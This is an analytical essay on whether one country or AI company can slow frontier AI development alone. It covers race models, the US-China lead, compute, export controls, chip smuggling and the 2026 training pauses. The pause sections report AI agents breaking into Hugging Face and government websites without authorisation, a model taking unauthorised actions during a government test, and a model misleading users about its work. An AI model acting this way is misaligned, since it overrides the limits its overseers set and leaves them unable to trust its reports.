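Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list four assumptions behind the case for racing: that AGI is feasible soon; that whoever controls it first gains a *decisive strategic advantage*, enough power to dominate everyone else; that a country's security depends on who gets that advantage; and that some rival is already racing or probably will. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher and prominent supporter of this view, who in 2024 called the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful".

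In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that the assumption that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would let one state dominate the others undermines the case for racing. Rivals would have reason to attack the project before it succeeded. For that level of dominance, the system would also have to improve so fast that its builders might lose control of it, and the few people in charge of it could dominate their own country too.

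Katzke and Futerman's own example shows why a state might race anyway. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it holds back, which it considers just as bad. It then builds, because that is the lower risk. They reply that both states would rather hold back if each expected the other to, and that far from perfect verification could give them enough confidence. With these figures, though, the United States would have to be more than 90 percent sure of China's restraint. If it put its own risk of losing control at 40 percent, it would have to be only more than 60 percent sure.

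Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum turn the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma by changing three payoffs. They lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1, because racing raises the risk of AI takeover, misuse and war. This makes the dilemma worse but doesn't remove it, since a state still does better by racing, getting 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. They then lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because rivals can steal or sabotage a leading system and a small lead may not bring dominance. Finally, they raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because cooperation reduces the dangers and can build trust. Only the last two changes affect whether a state would race against a rival that holds back, so their case depends on how much a lone racer would gain. Warning that a mutual race would be terrible is not enough to make that case,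 since someone who sees a prisoner's dilemma can agree.

In July 2025, they also doubted that a race for AGI was under way. Governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many strong models were free to download. If they were right, a country that raced could create the rival it feared. That evidence is more than a year old, and it concerns states more than companies.

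Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, put numbers on the conditions for restraint. In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that wins after racing causes a catastrophe 15 percent of the time, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. The value of a safe victory is 1, and *C* is the cost of catastrophe on the same scale. If the states are equally capable and the loser gets nothing, racing against a paused rival raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to about 82 percent, at one setting of their uncertainty parameter. Their formulas then give three ranges:

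- When *C* is below about 1.6, both states race.
- When *C* is between about 1.6 and 8.9, they may both race or both pause.
- When *C* is above about 8.9, both pause, whatever each expects of the other.

Fudenberg and Koh found the same three regions for firms. If the loser still gets 0.3, because some of the benefits spread, the boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. If capabilities are unequal, the stronger state may pause while the weaker one races, because only the weaker one needs the extra speed.

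A "pause" in this model is milder than a typical moratorium, since one of the two paused states still wins and gets a safe superintelligence. That makes restraint look like a smaller sacrifice than a long halt would be. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as damaging. Their examples include President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

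Other models combine some of these considerations. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, includes the returns that states earn along the way and their beliefs about costs and timing. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding cumulative risks, such as misuse and misalignment, could create conditions for cooperation.

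Supporters and opponents of racing both accept that a mutual race is dangerous and that a country may lose badly by holding back alone. They disagree about how much a lone winner would gain, how likely the winner would be to lose control of what it built, and whether a country's decision affects its rival's. Supporters tend to treat the rival's decision as settled. For example, Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, answered a call to prohibit superintelligence by pointing to Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a plan to develop it with more than $53 billion of investment.

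Restraint is much harder to justify if the rival will race whatever happens. In the example with equal states, *C* would have to be above 8.9, rather than 1.6, for pausing to be the better choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do in that situation, and say that no actor is certain to race.

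## How far can a leading group slow down, or slow its rivals?

A group that is ahead can slow down for a while even if its rivals never do, but its lead limits the total delay. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and both sides can advance at the same speed. If the leader stops, its rival catches up in six months. If it continues at half speed, the rival catches up after twelve months, at a capability the leader could have reached in six. Either way, the frontier ends up six months behind its old schedule. Half speed spreads the same delay over a longer period, which may suit safety researchers better.

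The budget grows if the leader can keep up with its rival while using only part of its resources, or if it can slow the rival down. Most of the evidence on both possibilities comes from the contest between the United States and China.

### How long is the lead?

Researchers measure the American lead by giving both countries' models the same tests and finding how long ago an American model first reached the best Chinese model's current score. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one capabilities index, found that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months.

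Several measurements of the lag from 2026 are shorter. The best *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, have been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January, according to Epoch AI (2026), and the strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese. The newest figure is from 4 December, when EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that this Chinese model took 93 days to match a closed American model on one index. On another, the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, it was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models. Yet Franzen's *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026) had reported in October that it scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on that index. The measured lag depends on which American model is used for comparison, and when.

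Government testers tend to find somewhat longer gaps. In April, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that recent Chinese models performed like American ones released four to seven months earlier in a British government test of hacking skills. That gap was six to ten months through most of 2025.

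Some of the disagreement comes from how the lag is measured. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that models arrive in jumps, so there is seldom an American model with the same score as the Chinese one. The estimate therefore depends on whether the Chinese model is compared with the next American model up, the next one down, or a line fitted through all the releases. For example, Epoch AI reported an average lag of four months alongside a gap of 8 index points. It also estimates that the frontier on that index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points is nearly seven months of progress.

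Three to eight months is a fair summary of these results. If the United States stopped completely, China might need longer than that to catch up because, as in Gan's model, a follower loses a source of ideas when the leader stops.

An individual company's lead is less secure. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra held the record on Epoch AI's index, at 169, until Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on 9 November, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Five points is about four months of progress at the usual rate. OpenAI's earlier lead was also uncertain, as Bogaart and colleagues put the chance that GPT-6 Astra was more capable than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at only 72 percent. These scores cover only released models, and a company may be further ahead or behind with its unreleased ones.

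### What the lead can pay for

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis endorsed it within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Axios). Amodei wrote that pacing within democracies "will be limited by the lead" that American companies have over authoritarian countries, chiefly China. He argued that if the companies slowed by more than this lead, Chinese projects would pull ahead and create a serious national security risk.

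Amodei (2026) also says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. A lead of three to eight months provides less time than that. The first two steps of Amodei's three-step plan, outside evaluators inside each company and coordination among companies in democratic countries, do nothing to slow China. The third is coordination with authoritarian governments, so gaining the full year or two seems to depend on the step that Amodei expects to be among the hardest.

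Amodei also thinks extra time is more useful now than it used to be. He argues that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because the models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a significant way, and researchers could have learned little from them about the dangers of later systems. If that is right, a leader should save its lead for when extra months are most useful. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* made a similar case in 2024, describing a healthy lead as the margin for error that democracies would need during the most dangerous period.

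Amodei has proposed a *waiting period*, a fixed delay before a new frontier model may be used to improve later models, of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that such a rule, if it began in January 2027 and covered every improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). These figures are medians of very wide ranges. Without a matching Chinese rule, the delay to white-collar automation could use up the whole American lead, or a little over half of it if the lead is eight months.

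Lifland still considers this far too little. The AI Futures Project thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence. It recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. The United States should then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, in the project's view, and if China seems determined to race regardless, resume as slowly as it can without losing while looking for ways to slow China. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable.

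Both sides assume that losing the lead would be very harmful. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) doubts that a small lead on model tests matters so much. A country can lead in cyber defence and trail in robotics or manufacturing, and an AI-driven drone still needs minerals, factories and trained crews. On this view, the danger depends on what one side can do to the other with a particular capability, and a country that slowed down for too long and fell a month or two behind might suffer little. The argument is weaker for a capability that spreads quickly through software, such as finding and exploiting flaws in an enemy's networks.

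### Compute as a second budget

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the US lead over China should be measured by compute, not by months of research progress. The United States is only months ahead in research but years ahead in compute, with about nine times as much as China. Bogaart and colleagues similarly report that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China.

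The advantage of a single laboratory is smaller. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times faster when their models are equally capable. These two numbers correspond to an exponent λ of about 0.5 in the research equation. With the chess program's value of 0.39, research would be only 1.6 times faster, and with the average published estimate of 0.2, about 1.3 times.

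Whatever the exponent, a laboratory with 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese rival can match the rival's research with 29 percent of its compute, leaving the rest for safety, security and running products. If it used 57 percent, it would have twice as much compute on research as the rival. At Parrack's exponent it would then advance about 1.4 times as fast, so its lead would grow even with more than two-fifths of its compute held back from research.

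Compute is also used to run finished AI systems. If the United States has nine units of compute and China has one, and each puts half a unit into research, the United States has 8.5 units left and China has 0.5. The United States then has 17 times as much for AI workers, cyber defence and military uses. This assumes a single American research effort. If four American companies each matched the Chinese effort separately, the ratio would still be 14 to 1.

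Parrack also thinks slowing down may delay progress less than people expect. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release set OpenAI back by weeks to months in 2026, and a steadier pace might have avoided them. That is plausible, but one company's setbacks are weak evidence that careful development is as fast as rushing.

A more serious difficulty is that the lead should have widened over the years if compute makes American research nearly twice as fast, but the measurements above show no sign of that. One explanation is that Chinese developers get much of their progress from other sources. Anthropic, in a policy paper summarised by The Decoder, names smuggled chips, American compute rented through foreign data centres, and systematic copying of American models. Parrack would answer that the past understates the advantage, because compute will turn into speed more readily as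 AI systems take over more of the research. This forecast may well be true, but the measurements don't yet show it.

Parrack first considers the danger of copying. A company can train its own model on the answers of a better one, a method called *distillation*, or spies can steal the files that contain a finished model. If China can close most of the gap overnight this way, the American lead is of little use. Parrack argues that slowing down would give American laboratories time to improve their security. The advantage in compute is less vulnerable to theft, because a country with a ninth of the compute can run only about a ninth as many copies of a stolen model.

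Parrack's next objection is that China might pool its compute in one project while the United States cannot. The 3.5-fold advantage is over a single Chinese laboratory. If that laboratory holds less than 29 percent of China's compute, the advantage disappears when the government gives it the rest. American companies could pool their compute too, but Amodei notes that some forms of coordination between them face legal obstacles and would need government support.

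The United States might also lose its lead by accident. This is a serious worry because measurements of the lead disagree so widely. A government that believed it was eight months ahead and slowed down by six months would fall behind if its true lead was three. Parrack's remaining objection, that export controls could fail, is about the power to slow a rival.

### Holding something the rival needs

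A group with a small share of the world's resources can hold nearly all of something everybody needs. The Netherlands produces roughly 1 percent of the world's economic output. But the most advanced chips need machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and the AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* explains that only the Dutch firm ASML has ever made them. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC has to work without these machines, and its chips are worse and more often faulty.

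The American position rests mainly on Nvidia and a few other American companies that design most of the world's AI chips. In October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips with certain characteristics, and it tightened the rules a year later. In April 2025, it added a licence requirement for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had made to comply with the earlier rules. It lifted that restriction in July, and China then limited H20 imports.

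The effect on Chinese chipmaking looks large. Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, depends on scarce high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028, when it will also get about nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte. Together, the 2028 figures imply that Huawei will produce about 1 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would reach only about 11 percent.

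Export controls are probably not the only reason for the shortage. American private investment in AI was 23 times China's, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Companies with so much less money would have bought fewer chips even without the controls, though nobody knows how many fewer.

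### How China gets chips anyway

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) contains the most detailed estimate of how many AI chips have been smuggled into China. One method added up the chips that indictments and news reports described as diverted, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. It gave a median of about 530,000 chips through 2025, counted in units of Nvidia's H100. The other multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the amount each seemed to sell, and gave about 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of all the AI compute in China. The 90 percent range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mostly because nobody knows what fraction of smuggling the authorities detect.

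In March 2026, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro with running a $2.5 billion scheme to send servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia, according to Fortune (2026). He has pleaded not guilty. Stewart also notes that Chinese trade figures show servers worth $3.8 billion arriving from Malaysia in the fifteen months to June 2025, while Malaysia's figures show only $0.6 billion worth leaving for China. Investigators can document much less by tracing individual shipments. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that studies illicit networks, traced 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth $13.4 million in total.

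Some of the gaps are legal. American rules generally let Chinese companies rent computers in foreign data centres, with some restrictions on who uses them and for what. Epoch AI's estimate leaves out these rented computers.

Even perfect enforcement would have had a limited effect on research speed. By Parrack's exponent, a third less compute would have made Chinese research about a fifth slower. Research speed changes less than proportionally with compute, so America's compute advantage makes its research less than 3.5 times as fast, and China loses less speed when it loses compute. At that exponent, halving a rival's research speed would require taking away three-quarters of its compute.

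Loosening the rules could undo much of the effect. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that if the United States allowed the export of three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Anthropic argues in its policy paper that tighter controls, together with measures against distillation, could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would gain from such measures, though that does not make the estimate wrong.

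A lead of that length would cover the year or two that Amodei hoped for, but only if American companies slowed down. Controls on China lengthen the lead by slowing the follower, so if American companies kept going at full speed, the controls would have no direct effect on how fast the frontier advances.

### Threatening a rival's data centres

A state with few chips of its own might still be able to stop others from using theirs. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state seemed close to dominating the others with AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and, if those failed, perhaps with physical attacks on data centres. Expecting this, no state would try to dominate.

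The main objection is that such threats invite escalation. Deterrence works best when everyone can see where the line is, but outsiders can't see a company's most advanced systems, so a government would have to guess how close its rival was to crossing it. A mistaken guess could start a war between nuclear powers. The threat also gives the target a reason to hide its project or speed it up.

Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, that China might act before an American advantage became permanent. If Chinese leaders believed American companies were close to AGI, they could move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American projects. This also complicates Parrack's argument, because the nine-to-one compute advantage that gives the United States room to slow down may look threatening to China. The advantage would look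 less threatening if China could verify that the United States was slowing down.

### When a small share gives a lot of leverage

A supplier of one input has more influence than its share of world resources suggests when buyers cannot do without the input, cannot replace it soon and cannot get it from someone else. ASML's machines meet the first two conditions and, because they are huge and few, largely meet the third. Chips are much easier to get from someone else, because a buyer can resell them through a shell company or rent them out over the internet.

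Withholding supplies slows a rival sooner when the stock turns over faster. A rival cut off from new chips keeps all the chips it already owns. But quarterly additions of AI compute have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Bogaart and colleagues, and if growth is steady at that rate, about 60 percent of all the compute ever installed is less than a year old. A country cut off from new chips would therefore be far behind within a year or two. A cut-off from chip-printing machines would take longer to have an effect, since factories can keep using the machines they have.

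Using this influence also weakens it. A country that loses access to foreign chips has a strong reason to develop its own. Huawei, for example, plans a new design for 2030 that stacks circuits vertically to make up for its lack of the best chipmaking machines. A supplier can keep its customers dependent by never threatening to cut them off, but then it gets no concessions from them.

Finally, who loses access to a technology matters as much as who controls it. If the Netherlands withholds ASML's machines only from China, it affects China's place in the race but doesn't slow the leading companies. If it refused to sell or service the machines anywhere, it could eventually slow the frontier for everyone, despite producing only about 1 percent of the world's output. It would then face pressure from every country that wanted the chips, including its allies, and an economy of that size would give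 it little means to resist.

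## What has happened when one group held back alone?

A group that supplies nothing vital to others can still decline to build or release something itself. Few groups have done this on purpose. These cases show what rivals did in the meantime, but not what would have happened if the same group had raced.

### Firearms in Japan

Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543. Within a few decades, Japanese smiths were making them in large numbers and generals were building armies around them. The Tokugawa family, who ruled the country as shoguns (military rulers) from 1603 to 1868, then took control of the main gunmakers and limited who could order from them, and production fell. By the early 1640s, the shoguns had also barred Japanese people from travelling abroad and shut out all Europeans except the Dutch, who could trade only at Nagasaki.

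Noel Perrin made the story of Japan's turn away from guns famous in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), presenting it as proof that an advanced society can give up a weapon it has mastered. He gave several reasons for the change, including the warriors' attachment to the sword.

Historians of Japan doubt much of the story that the country gave up guns. The shoguns regulated guns but never abolished them, and orders would have fallen even without regulation, because Japan had no large war for more than two centuries after 1638. Lords kept guns in their armouries. David Howell's 2009 article on firearms in Tokugawa society describes farmers who kept guns to protect their crops from boar and deer. Japan seems to have stopped improving its guns, which is less remarkable than giving them up.

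Gunmakers elsewhere kept improving their weapons. By the 1850s, Western armies and navies had rifled barrels and explosive shells, while Japan's standard gun was still the matchlock. In 1853, the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with four warships to demand that Japan open its ports, and he returned the next year with a larger fleet and got a treaty. Further treaties in 1858 limited Japan's control over its own tariffs and exempted foreigners from its courts. Some of the lords bought modern rifles, and in 1868 they overthrew the last shogun.

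Whatever the shoguns intended, Japan kept the military technology they preferred for about two centuries. Distance and closed ports made that possible, but the policy had no visible effect on the pace of gunmaking in Europe. When distance no longer protected it, Japan had to catch up within fifteen years under terms that other countries had written.

### Two language models

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). OpenAI described how the model worked and released a version less than a tenth of the size, but held back the full model because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

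Other groups built comparable models in less time than that. By May, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had built Grover, a model the same size as the full GPT-2. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University released their own copy of the full GPT-2, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. That same month, Nvidia announced a model more than five times as large. When OpenAI finally released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

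OpenAI tried to delay public access to one model, GPT-2, and delayed it by about six months. It wasn't trying to slow research, and it had published enough of the method for others to follow. The case is therefore a fair test of whether one company can keep a known technique to itself, but a poor one of whether it can slow progress at the frontier.

Anthropic's decision in 2022 is a closer example of one group holding back alone. By that summer, the company had trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, but chose not to release it, partly to do more safety testing and partly to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* in 2023 that rumours of an Anthropic chatbot had circulated inside OpenAI shortly before its managers decided to launch. Google announced a rival, Bard, in February 2023, and Anthropic released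 Claude in March.

By not releasing Claude in August, Anthropic may have delayed the public race by about three months. Its restraint also made OpenAI the market leader. If the rumours did hurry OpenAI, it was reacting to a product that Anthropic was deliberately keeping off the market.

### Clauses for when a rival does not hold back

Since 2023, leading AI companies have published policies listing the capabilities that would require them to add safeguards or stop. Several of these policies allow the company to relax its commitments if competitors do less.

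The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) has a looser provision, under which the company's adoption of some protections may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones.

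Anthropic had made the firmest promise. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 committed it to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic reasoned that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the new text, describes the main change as the end of Anthropic's commitment to withhold potentially unsafe models even when somebody else has released one first. In June, Anthropic conceded that a pause by one company would mostly give others the lead.

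The remaining commitments are softer. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* highlights regular risk reports, a published safety roadmap, and points at which senior executives and the board can veto a big advance in capabilities.

One can defend such clauses as honest. A promise that a company would break under pressure is worth little, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms both hold back because each will race if the other does. But that arrangement also requires each firm to slow down when the other does. OpenAI's clause covers only what it may do when a rival is less careful. Each company also judges for itself whether a competitor's safeguards are comparable, usually without seeing them. One careless release could therefore give several companies grounds to relax their safeguards at once.

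### OpenAI stops, twice

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, as Chan and colleagues describe. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model still in development, might have critical hacking capabilities, and delayed it. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. It also began to monitor its models' internal activity and actions far more widely, which takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored models use. OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research".

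OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, did not appear to follow. On 14 August, Anthropic said that its most capable models needed no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later, it disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. The pause followed two incidents reported in late July, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). In one, the model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the British government's AI Security Institute.

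So both companies had stopped part of their training, probably at overlapping times, and the public learned of Anthropic's pause only afterwards. If OpenAI didn't know about it either, it was holding back with no assurance that its rival was doing the same. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model struggle to trust each other in this situation.

Some people in the industry credited the pauses to the employees' summer petition, which both companies endorsed within hours of its publication. Nolan also quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, who welcomed the pauses but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of one-off decisions. Each company had acted after its own systems misbehaved, and the two had not agreed on when to stop or restart.

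In September, OpenAI paused again. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company stopped training its most advanced models after agents exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without authorisation. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident of additional safeguards.

A week later, on 28 September, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model pressed on with tasks without asking permission, sometimes misled users about what it had or hadn't done, and at times tried to use outside tools when that might be unsafe.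 It was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult work without help, but OpenAI decided that it wasn't reliable enough to release.

It is hard to find evidence that any of this affected the frontier. After the August pause, OpenAI still held first place on Epoch AI's index until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, six weeks after OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI might have kept first place if it had released Astra, though only OpenAI could know how that model would have scored. Eight days after Anthropic's release, OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for the next version.

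OpenAI gave up one product but did not change direction. Zeff reports that it planned to work on making future models safer, and expected those models to be even more capable. The company also had ordinary commercial reasons to drop the product, since a model that lies to customers about its work is a bad product regardless of catastrophic risk.

### Anthropic slows down at twice the speed

On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced the most deliberate attempt so far by a single company to slow itself. Anthropic had planned to begin *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models in November. It will now begin in January at the earliest, a delay of at least six weeks. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, lists the other measures:

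- Anthropic has adopted a waiting period of 14 days before a new frontier model may help to build better ones.
- It has paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse, and some launches have slipped as a result.
- It has moved dozens of technical staff from improving capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others.

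Amodei says no incident prompted the delay, which sets it apart from the summer's pauses. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety work by January.

Anthropic, the company that is slowing down, has also been improving its models faster. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent staff to work at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

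The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index, on which scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other ways of analysing the data give results from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR suggests that Anthropic's older scores may have understated its models, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or that other developers may tune their models more closely to the tests.

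METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, while other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to withhold information that could speed up other developers.

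I think "about twice" is a reasonable central guess, though the true figure could be much higher or lower. If it is right, a six-week delay makes only a small difference. Even if the delay stopped all progress for six weeks, which it doesn't, Anthropic would have 46 weeks of progress in the year at 1.9 times the speed of the earlier period, and would still average about 1.7 times that speed over the whole year.

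A company that limits itself by its own rules also has to notice when they apply. Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up the company's research, and in the autumn Anthropic said it had reached that threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed low catastrophic risk, but thinks those models may plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If so, the warning came months late, a much longer delay than the 14 days for which Anthropic now keeps each new model out of its research.

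### How much time do these measures buy?

The AI Futures Project also ran Anthropic's own measures through the forecasting model behind its estimate for the 60- to 90-day rule. Lifland gives the median delay to two milestones, AI that could fully automate AI research and AI that could do nearly all white-collar work:

| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
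|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, as Amodei proposes for the whole industry | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

In the model, the six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true effect is slightly larger.

A 14-day wait before using each new model can slow AI progress more than a single six-week delay to pretraining, because it repeatedly slows the feedback loop in which better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Suppose every new model doubles the speed of research. During each wait, researchers work with the old model at half the speed they could have had, so they lose seven days. After four generations, they are four weeks behind. During the pretraining delay, research continues, and the run can probably use whatever researchers learn in the meantime,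 which would make up for much of the lost time.

The estimates for the waiting periods rest on generous assumptions. The estimate for the longer rule assumes that it begins in January and covers every improvement, and the 14-day figures assume that Anthropic keeps its wait for the whole period in which AI speeds up its own development. Anthropic's wait is currently an experiment and covers only models that advance the frontier, so a company could make many small improvements without triggering it.

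The effect on the world depends on what rivals do. If Anthropic would otherwise reach the second milestone two weeks before anyone else, and it alone observes a wait that delays it by four weeks, another company reaches the milestone first, two weeks later than Anthropic would have.

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic is giving up a good part of its lead or position among them. Lifland's model instead estimates how much the delay postpones the arrival of dangerous AI, and puts that at two or three days.

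### Does a good example pull rivals along?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that one company acting alone can start a "Race to the Top", in which it shows that a responsible practice is possible and market pressure then pushes the others to adopt it. Much of that pressure comes from hiring. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

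There is evidence that one group's restraint can lead others to take similar steps. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* credits Anthropic's original policy with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar frameworks, and lawmakers in California and New York later wrote the idea into state law. In September, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, and the accord AI companies signed at the White House at the end of that month called for similar measures.

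But a company can copy these practices without falling behind. Publishing a safety framework or letting in a few evaluators takes a rival very little time, while copying a six-week delay sets it back six weeks unless everyone delays together. Anthropic's own history suggests that setting an example has less influence when it comes to delays. Its promise to pause stood for more than two years before the company dropped it, on the ground that others might go ahead without strong safeguards.

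The first reactions to the November announcement were mixed. On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that they also proposed shared safety standards. According to Constantin, Google DeepMind had moved the other way a day before Amodei's essay, crediting self-improvement for the latest leap in its Gemini models.

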